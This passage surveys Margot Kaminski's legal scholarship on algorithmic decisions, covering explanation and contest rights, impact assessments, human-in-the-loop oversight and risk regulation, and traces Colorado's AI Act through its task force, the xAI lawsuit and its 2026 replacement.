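Even if the right exists, it may not do much good. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which an explanation gives people the illusion of a remedy. Privacy law has long relied too heavily on ordinary people to find out about a problem, understand it and pursue it themselves. An applicant refused a loan may just try another lender. Even if she reads her explanation, she cannot learn from it whether the software rejects too many people from her neighborhood. Edwards and Veale would keep individual rights but give more attention to other tools, such as impact assessments and agencies that act on users' behalf.

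Kaminski had answered an earlier version of this argument in a 2018 review for Jotwell. She praised Edwards and Veale for showing Americans how much of the GDPR besides Article 22 applies to algorithms, and conceded that people might not use their rights. But she thought they had dismissed individual transparency too quickly. The GDPR relies on companies to help regulate themselves through codes of conduct, certification and assessments that they need not publish. Without outside scrutiny, she wrote, such a system could be captured by industry or miss what the public and independent experts know. She had made similar criticisms of the trade office's advisory committees and of the Commerce Department's privacy talks.

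Kaminski (2019), in *Binary Governance*, developed the reply into a theory. She separated three concerns about automated decisions, which the loan can illustrate:

- **Dignity.** The lender has treated the woman as a set of data points and given her no chance to speak for herself.
- **Justification.** The software may have used a factor that predicts repayment but is not a legitimate reason to refuse credit, such as the shops she uses.
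- **Consequences.** The software may be inaccurate or biased. Kaminski calls this concern "instrumental", because regulation here is a means of preventing such problems.

An appeal gives the woman a hearing and forces the lender to defend its reasons, but it is a poor way to find bias, which may show only across thousands of applications. A regulator or auditor can look for such patterns, but an audit does not give her a hearing. Kaminski therefore proposed combining individual due process rights with oversight of whole systems by government and companies working together. She regarded the GDPR as an example of this combination and thought other countries could learn from its strengths and weaknesses. She also expected individual rights and system oversight to conflict at times.

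This answers Edwards and Veale only in part. It explains why a society might want the right even if few people use it, but it does not make the right easier to use. Both sides want individual rights and systemic oversight, and they differ mainly in emphasis, though the titles of their papers suggest a wider disagreement. Kaminski's CV links the article to the University of Colorado Provost's Faculty Achievement Award, which she received in 2019 while still untenured. In 2022 she defended individual rights again in an essay subtitled "Please, a Little Optimism".

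### Impact assessments

Kaminski next looked for a way to connect the two parts, working with Gianclaudio Malgieri, a European data protection scholar whom she had thanked in "Binary Governance". Article 35 of the GDPR requires an organization to carry out an impact assessment before it uses personal data in ways likely to pose a high risk. The assessment describes the system, the harm it could do and what the organization will do about it. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR* (2020), Kaminski and Malgieri argued that these assessments could also serve the people affected.

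Kaminski and Malgieri called the result "multi-layered explanations". A lender preparing its assessment would have to work out what its software does in general and how it affects different groups. The public and the regulator could use that information, and the lender could draw on it to explain a single refusal. The woman could then compare her own result with how the system treats people like her, which she could not do with an explanation of her case alone. Kaminski and Malgieri therefore thought the debate over the right to explanation had been too narrow.

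The company writes the assessment itself, and the GDPR does not require it to publish the result, so a lender could treat the assessment as paperwork or withhold anything embarrassing. Kaminski and Malgieri acknowledged shortcomings in the process and called for a model assessment. Their paper won a Privacy Papers for Policymakers award from the Future of Privacy Forum, and Kaminski presented at the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate on February 6, 2020, in connection with the award. She returned to the limits of such tools in "Regulating the Risks of AI" (2023).

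### The right to contest

An explanation may tell the woman that the lender used someone else's unpaid bill, but to get the loan she still has to persuade somebody to change the decision. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argued that the United States should give individuals a right to contest such decisions. American proposals at the time mostly concerned audits and impact assessments. Kaminski and Urban wanted to add an appeal based on due process, the principle that people should have notice and a hearing before an important decision stands. They wanted to adapt it to private companies that make very large numbers of decisions quickly. Jennifer Urban, a law professor at Berkeley, became the first chair of California's privacy agency in 2021.

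American law already does some of this for credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give their main reasons for refusing an applicant, and other legislation lets people dispute errors in their credit reports. But neither gives applicants a general right to have a person reconsider the refusal.

Kaminski and Urban examined four existing systems and derived four models from them. The models differ in whether the law sets detailed rules for an appeal or only a broad standard, and in whether it guarantees only a procedure or also specifies when the person should win. The table shows which system each model most resembles and how the model would apply to the loan.

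| Model | Closest existing system | What the applicant would get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broad standard, procedure only | The GDPR's right to contest | The lender must consider her challenge but largely decides how |
| Detailed rules, procedure only | US notice and takedown for online copyright | Fixed steps for her challenge and the lender's response |
| Broad standard, with substantive rights | The EU "right to be forgotten" | A right to reversal if the refusal fails a general test, such as relevance |
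| Detailed rules, with substantive rights | The US Fair Credit Billing Act | Fixed steps, and a list of errors that the lender must correct |

The first model gives the company the most discretion. The GDPR clearly establishes a right to contest decisions, but Kaminski and Urban noted that European regulators had given little useful guidance on what contesting one involves. Detailed rules are easier to enforce. Under the Fair Credit Billing Act, for instance, a card issuer must acknowledge a written dispute within 30 days and resolve it within 90. But rules fixed in advance may not suit decisions as different as loans, university admissions and vaccine distribution, all of which the article discusses. Colorado Law gave Kaminski its Jules Milstein Scholarship Award for the article in 2022.

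In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) raised a different doubt about explanations. In law, the duty to give reasons works largely by making a human decision maker more careful. It doesn't have that effect on software, so an explanation written for the applicant may do little except make the refusal look more legitimate, and could even mislead her into accepting a bad decision. An appeal to a person avoids part of this problem, because the reviewer has to give reasons and can change the result. It works only if the reviewer has the time and authority to disagree with the software, a problem Kaminski and two co-authors discussed in "Humans in the Loop" (2023).

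Low use remains a problem for appeals as well as explanations. Urban's earlier research on notice and takedown found that people whose material was removed seldom used the procedure for restoring it. In *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, Kaminski and Malgieri proposed several forms of a group right to contest AI systems. With such a right, an organization could challenge the lender's software for many applicants at once, including those who would never have appealed alone.

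### Europe or California?

The GDPR influenced American law less directly than many people assumed. California passed the California Consumer Privacy Act in June 2018, a month after the GDPR took effect, and more than half the states soon considered broad privacy bills or set up task forces. In "Catalyzing Privacy Law" (2021), Kaminski, Anupam Chander of Georgetown and William McGeveran of the University of Minnesota asked which of the two laws the states were copying.

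Their answer was California's law. They found that it differed from the GDPR in its approach, not just in its strictness. European law requires organizations to have a legal basis before using personal data. California's law generally allows companies to collect and use data, but requires them to tell people about it and let them opt out of its sale. They credited the spread of privacy bills less to powerful governments than to individual campaigners, who borrowed ideas across borders. In California, the real estate developer Alastair Mactaggart had pushed the legislature to act by paying for a ballot initiative.

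The thesis fits the early bills better than the laws that followed. Virginia passed a privacy statute in March 2021 that used European terms such as "controller" and "processor" and differed from California's in structure. Most later states followed Virginia's statute more closely than California's. But they kept the American practice of letting companies use data until someone objects, so the thesis was right that US states had not adopted the GDPR's basic approach.

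Colorado's own privacy act, also passed in 2021, is a mixture of this kind. A provision worded much like Article 22 lets people opt out of profiling used for important decisions, including decisions about lending. But the act exempts financial institutions covered by the federal financial privacy law, so a woman whose bank refused her a loan in Denver could not use the act against the bank.

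## AI law and Colorado policy, 2022 to 2026

Some laws require a person to take part before a decision by software becomes final, not just to hear appeals afterward. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Kaminski and Nicholson Price asked what such a person can realistically achieve. Crootof, of the University of Richmond, had written about autonomous weapons, and Price, of the University of Michigan, about medical AI. The three disagreed about whether people or algorithms generally decide better, so they took no side and wrote about how to regulate systems that use both.

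### Why adding a person can cause new failures

The authors define a "human in the loop" as someone involved in a particular decision that an algorithm also helps to make. More than forty government policies already required this kind of human involvement or oversight, often without stating the person's role.

Crootof and colleagues used the term "MABA-MABA trap" for the common mistake of assuming that a system combining people and machines will have the strengths of both, with machines handling routine tasks and people improvising. The name comes from lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at", the first of which Paul Fitts drew up in 1951 for air traffic control. They argued that the combination also has weaknesses of its own. People tend to trust a machine's answer too much, lose skills they no longer practice, and find it hard to stay alert when little is happening.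 Handovers are also risky. US safety investigators found 16 cases in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than a second before a crash, too late for a driver to act.

The August 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain shows how several of these problems can combine. The captain distrusted a new navigation system that kept making errors, so he ran it in manual mode, not knowing that this switched off safeguards. Control of the steering passed between stations without the helmsmen noticing, partly because the display used very small type. The ship hit another vessel, and ten sailors died. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and went on installing a modified version of the system. Kaminski and her co-authors thought the law often does the same, blaming the person nearest the accident instead of those who designed or bought the machine.

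A human reviewer can still make a large difference. Michigan used software called MIDAS to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud. A later audit found that 93 percent of the accusations the software made alone were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those a person also reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but even 44 percent is far too high for a system that took money from people's wages.

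Whether a person helps therefore depends on the job lawmakers have in mind. The authors identified nine:

| Role | Why a person is there |
| --- | --- |
| Corrective | To catch errors and bias, or adjust a result to unusual circumstances |
| Resilience | To take over or stop the system when it fails |
| Justificatory | To give reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | To show respect for the person it affects |
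| Accountability | To bear legal or moral responsibility |
| Stand-in | To show that somebody has done something about automation |
| Friction | To slow the system down |
| Warm body | To keep a human job |
| Interface | To help people use the system |

These roles need different powers. A loan officer who is there to correct mistakes must be able to reverse a refusal. One who only explains the refusal needs to understand how the software reached it, but not the power to reverse it. An officer who is there to take the blame needs neither that power nor that understanding. The roles can also conflict, or people can use one to disguise another, as when a profession defends its members' jobs by saying that only they can catch errors.

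"Humans in the Loop" asked lawmakers to state the human's role, to consider the setting and the law that already applies there, and to regulate the whole system, including the software's design and the reviewer's training and workload. It drew examples from railroads, nuclear power and medical devices. Federal rules, for example, require designers of automatic train controls to allow for how much information an operator can process. The 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act did much less. It required developers to make oversight possible, but the organization using the system only had to follow the instructions and had no duty to train the overseer or give them authority. The final Act, adopted in 2024, requires that overseers of high-risk systems have training and authority.

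The railroad model works best when everyone agrees on the goal. A regulator can count crashes, but it's much harder to test whether a reviewer has protected an applicant's dignity. Kaminski and her co-authors acknowledged this difficulty, and that keeping a person in the loop will sometimes not be worth the regulation needed to make it work.

### Risk regulation and what it misses

Meanwhile, lawmakers were settling on risk regulation for AI. Like environmental law, this approach requires organizations to assess and reduce likely harms in advance. *Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) compared laws and proposals of this kind, including the draft EU AI Act, the GDPR, bills in Congress and Washington State, and a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

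She counted herself among the scholars who had called for this approach, and she found the case for it convincing within limits. A person may be unable to prove in court that an AI system caused an injury, because the system is opaque and its makers could not foresee what it would do. Some harms have not happened yet, or affect so many people so slightly that nobody has reason to sue. Advance rules can change a design before anyone suffers, and a specialist agency can develop expertise that judges lack. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) adds that a regulator that concentrates on high-risk uses saves its own resources and avoids holding back harmless uses.

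Kaminski objected to using risk regulation alone, and to treating it as a single thing. She separated at least four models:

- **Quantitative assessment**, which US agencies developed between the 1960s and 1980s for dangers such as toxic chemicals.
- **Democratic oversight**, as under the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their projects and hear from the public.
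- **The British version**, in which a regulator directs its staff and enforcement toward the greatest risks.
- **Enterprise risk management**, in which an organization runs its own internal process, as in NIST's framework.

The choice affects who can hold a company to account. Outsiders can read an impact assessment and object to it under the environmental model, but under enterprise risk management the company may never release it.

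All four come with what Kaminski called "policy baggage". Risk regulation usually assumes that people will use a technology and tries to repair it, so the option of not using it gets little attention. Her example was NarxCare, software that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. Researchers warned that its scores could be biased against women, but few people seriously proposed abandoning it. Risk regulation also works best on things regulators can count, such as crashes or wrong doses of medicine, and does badly with lost privacy, dignity or autonomy. Kaminski thought the people it overlooked were typically already disadvantaged.

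Fairness is especially difficult because some people think it means treating everyone identically, while others think it requires correcting existing inequality. An engineer who picks a statistical test of fairness is choosing between these views, even though the choice looks technical. Orwat and colleagues found the same difficulty with human dignity, data protection and the common good in the EU's draft, and worried that such choices would lack democratic legitimacy.

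The last gap is that risk regulation rarely compensates people harmed when prevention fails. Without their lawsuits, regulators also lose a source of information about what went wrong. Kaminski suggested considering liability, conditional licenses, legal requirements for a system's design, and more ways for the public to take part. She made the argument for a policy audience in Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, published in April 2023. The AI company Imbue, on its web page *Risk regulation*, quotes her suggestion from that piece that lawmakers look at fields such as health law that take these risks more seriously.

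Her additions also have drawbacks. Licensing is slow and favors companies that can afford it, and lawsuits bring back the problems of proof that made risk regulation attractive. Both make more sense as supplements to risk regulation for the most dangerous uses than as a replacement for it, which is consistent with how she presented them.

### Facial recognition and privacy rules, 2022

In February 2022, Kaminski testified to a Colorado Senate committee on SB 22-113, a facial recognition bill that became law that year. Her CV lists her as a member of the state's Task Force for the Consideration of Facial Recognition Services starting in 2022.

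The law put a person in the loop for decisions with significant effects. "Humans in the Loop" used police facial recognition to show what that would require. If the reviewer's job is to prevent wrongful arrests, the police need software that meets a minimum standard of accuracy, and the reviewer needs training and enough job security to report problems. The authors did not endorse this solution because they thought a reviewer would do little to address the wider fear that the technology gives police too much power.

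The same year, Kaminski worked with the law school's Samuelson-Glushko Technology Law & Policy Clinic on comments to the state attorney general, who was preparing rules under the Colorado Privacy Act. She told Colorado Law that two students had gone through the Act looking for provisions that needed detailed rules. The students researched how to design a request for consent and what makes an impact assessment successful, and pointed the office to European and Californian law. She said Colorado could either match other states, which lowers businesses' costs, or lead on consumer protection. In March 2022, she gave California's privacy agency a comparative talk on automated decisions.

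### A year on the EU AI Act

Kaminski spent part of her 2023–24 sabbatical at the European University Institute as a Fernand Braudel Senior Fellow. A second Fulbright-Schuman grant helped fund her research on the EU AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. She said that being among experts in European law helped her understand the Act from their perspective and explain it to Americans. She was also a faculty associate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, in 2023–24 according to her CV and in 2024–25 according to Colorado Law.

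### The Colorado AI Act and its task force

Colorado passed its AI Act, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems, which made important decisions about people or were a "substantial factor" in them, in areas such as jobs, housing and health care. The Act required developers and the companies using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies using the systems also had to run risk-management programs, carry out impact assessments, explain unfavorable decisions and offer an appeal. Kaminski had proposed a similar mixture of system-wide duties and individual rights in "Binary Governance". Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but expressed reservations, and the state set up a task force to suggest changes before the Act took effect.

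The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) lists 26 members. Senator Robert Rodriguez chaired the task force, and Representative Brianna Titone was vice chair. Two other legislators, Mark Baisley and Ron Weinberg, also served, as did Kaminski and Vivek Krishnamurthy, a colleague at Colorado Law. Other members included Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, Jon Nordmark of the software company Iterate.ai, Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports, Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, and Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum.

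The task force met six times between August 2024 and January 2025. It heard from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, and from groups including the American Civil Liberties Union. Kaminski spoke in September on legal and technical definitions of AI.

Definitions were one of the industry's main complaints. In *Implementation and potential modification of SB 24-205*, a letter to the task force, Chamber of Progress argued that it was nearly impossible to define AI rigorously without regulating all consumer software. The association believed that civil rights law already covered discrimination by algorithms. It asked for a delay at the least, and for sector-specific rules if there were gaps to close. (The letter is dated December 17, 2025, but its requests fit the previous December, before the task force reported.) Consumer and labor groups instead asked lawmakers to remove loopholes. The association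 was right about civil rights law, but it overlooked that applicants can only complain of discrimination they know about, and impact assessments were supposed to help find the rest.

The February 2025 report sorted the proposed changes by how close the two sides were:

| State of agreement | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Apparent consensus | A handful of fairly minor changes |
| Agreement likely with more time | Which decisions count as "consequential"; exemptions; what developers must tell the companies using their systems; when assessments are due |
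| Agreement dependent on a wider bargain | The definition of discrimination by algorithms; when companies must report to the attorney general; risk-management programs |
| Firm disagreement | "Substantial factor"; the duty of care; the exemption for businesses with fewer than 50 employees; a chance to fix violations before enforcement; trade secrets; the right to appeal |

The task force made no substantive recommendation on the last group and urged the two sides to keep talking. The report does not identify the positions of individual members, including Kaminski. She has described her job in policymaking as offering what she has learned from research and trying to "steer us a steady course as the waves of politics move around us."

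### Delay, lawsuit and replacement

The Act never took effect. Attempts to amend it failed in the 2025 regular session, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Legislators then postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the Act in federal court. LawFuel reported that the US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side on April 24, the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law. The department mainly argued that the Act's diversity provisions classified people by protected characteristics and so violated equal protection. Three days later, at the parties' joint request, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement until the court considered xAI's planned motion for an injunction.

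The legislature passed a replacement, SB 26-189, without waiting for the outcome. The vote was 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and Polis signed the bill on May 14, 2026. The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that xAI's lawsuit could delay it.

The replacement law removed several provisions the task force had failed to agree on. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but keeps duties of transparency, disclosure and recordkeeping. It replaces the disputed "substantial factor" test with one that covers technology that "materially influences" an important decision. CFO Dive reported that employers must describe the tool's role within 30 days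 of a decision that goes against someone. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and penalties can reach $20,000 per violation. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* adds that developers are liable only for uses they intended, marketed or agreed to by contract.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traced the changes to a report by a bipartisan legislative committee. That description cannot fit the February 2025 report, which left the duty of care unresolved, so Goodwin's account is not a reason to credit or blame Kaminski or the other members for the new law.

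Industry won most of the larger disputes. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* recorded industry's fear that the 2024 Act would drive technology companies out of Colorado, and the Act would have protected nobody if it never took effect. But the replacement keeps much of what individuals can use and removes most of the examination of whole systems, so it lacks the combination of the two that Kaminski favored. A rejected applicant in Colorado will learn that software influenced the result, but the company has no duty under this law to check whether it rejects some groups unfairly.

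### Free speech, the Lasky chair and a casebook

Companies can also challenge such laws under the First Amendment, a risk Kaminski had discussed in "Siri-ously 2.0". She returned to the subject in two articles for *The Yale Law Journal* and its online companion. In "Constructing AI Speech" (2024), she and Meg Leta Jones, of Georgetown, argued that law helps determine what a technology is, and rejected the common question of whether AI "disrupts" the law. Text from a chatbot may count as speech in one field of law and as a risky product in another, and lawmakers are responsible for choosing between those descriptions.

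"From Gods to Google", written with Rebecca Aviel, Toni Massaro and Andrew Woods, links free speech claims by religious objectors with those that technology companies now make against regulation. Kaminski is also preparing an article that would give judges a workable method for deciding First Amendment challenges to data privacy laws. She has been planning work in this area since at least 2022, under the title "Data as Speech Infrastructure".

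She received the 2025 Sandgrund Award for Best Consumer Rights Work, and that October Colorado Law announced her appointment as Moses Lasky Professor of Law. The school describes the chair as one of its highest faculty distinctions.

Her largest recent project is a textbook with Paul Ohm of Georgetown and Andrew Selbst of UCLA. In 2019, she and Selbst wrote a *New York Times* article, "The Legislation That Targets the Racist Impacts of Tech", about a federal bill that would have made large companies check their algorithms for discrimination.

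Kaminski's casebook with Ohm and Selbst grew out of a course Ohm first taught in fall 2023, according to the book's website, *Artificial Intelligence Law, a Casebook* (Kaminski, Ohm and Selbst, 2026). In January 2024 Ohm posted his reading list to help others who were about to teach the subject. The three consider AI law developed enough for an ordinary lecture course with a final exam, so their book emphasizes cases, statutes and rules over theory. Kaminski said in a 2022 interview that the University of Colorado Law School had no class on law and AI, but her CV now lists The Law of AI among her courses.

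On May 11, 2026, the authors posted an updated draft table of contents and announced that Foundation Press would publish the book in its University Casebook Series. They planned to finish it over the summer, in time for professors to adopt it that fall. On May 14, Polis signed the repeal of the Colorado AI Act.
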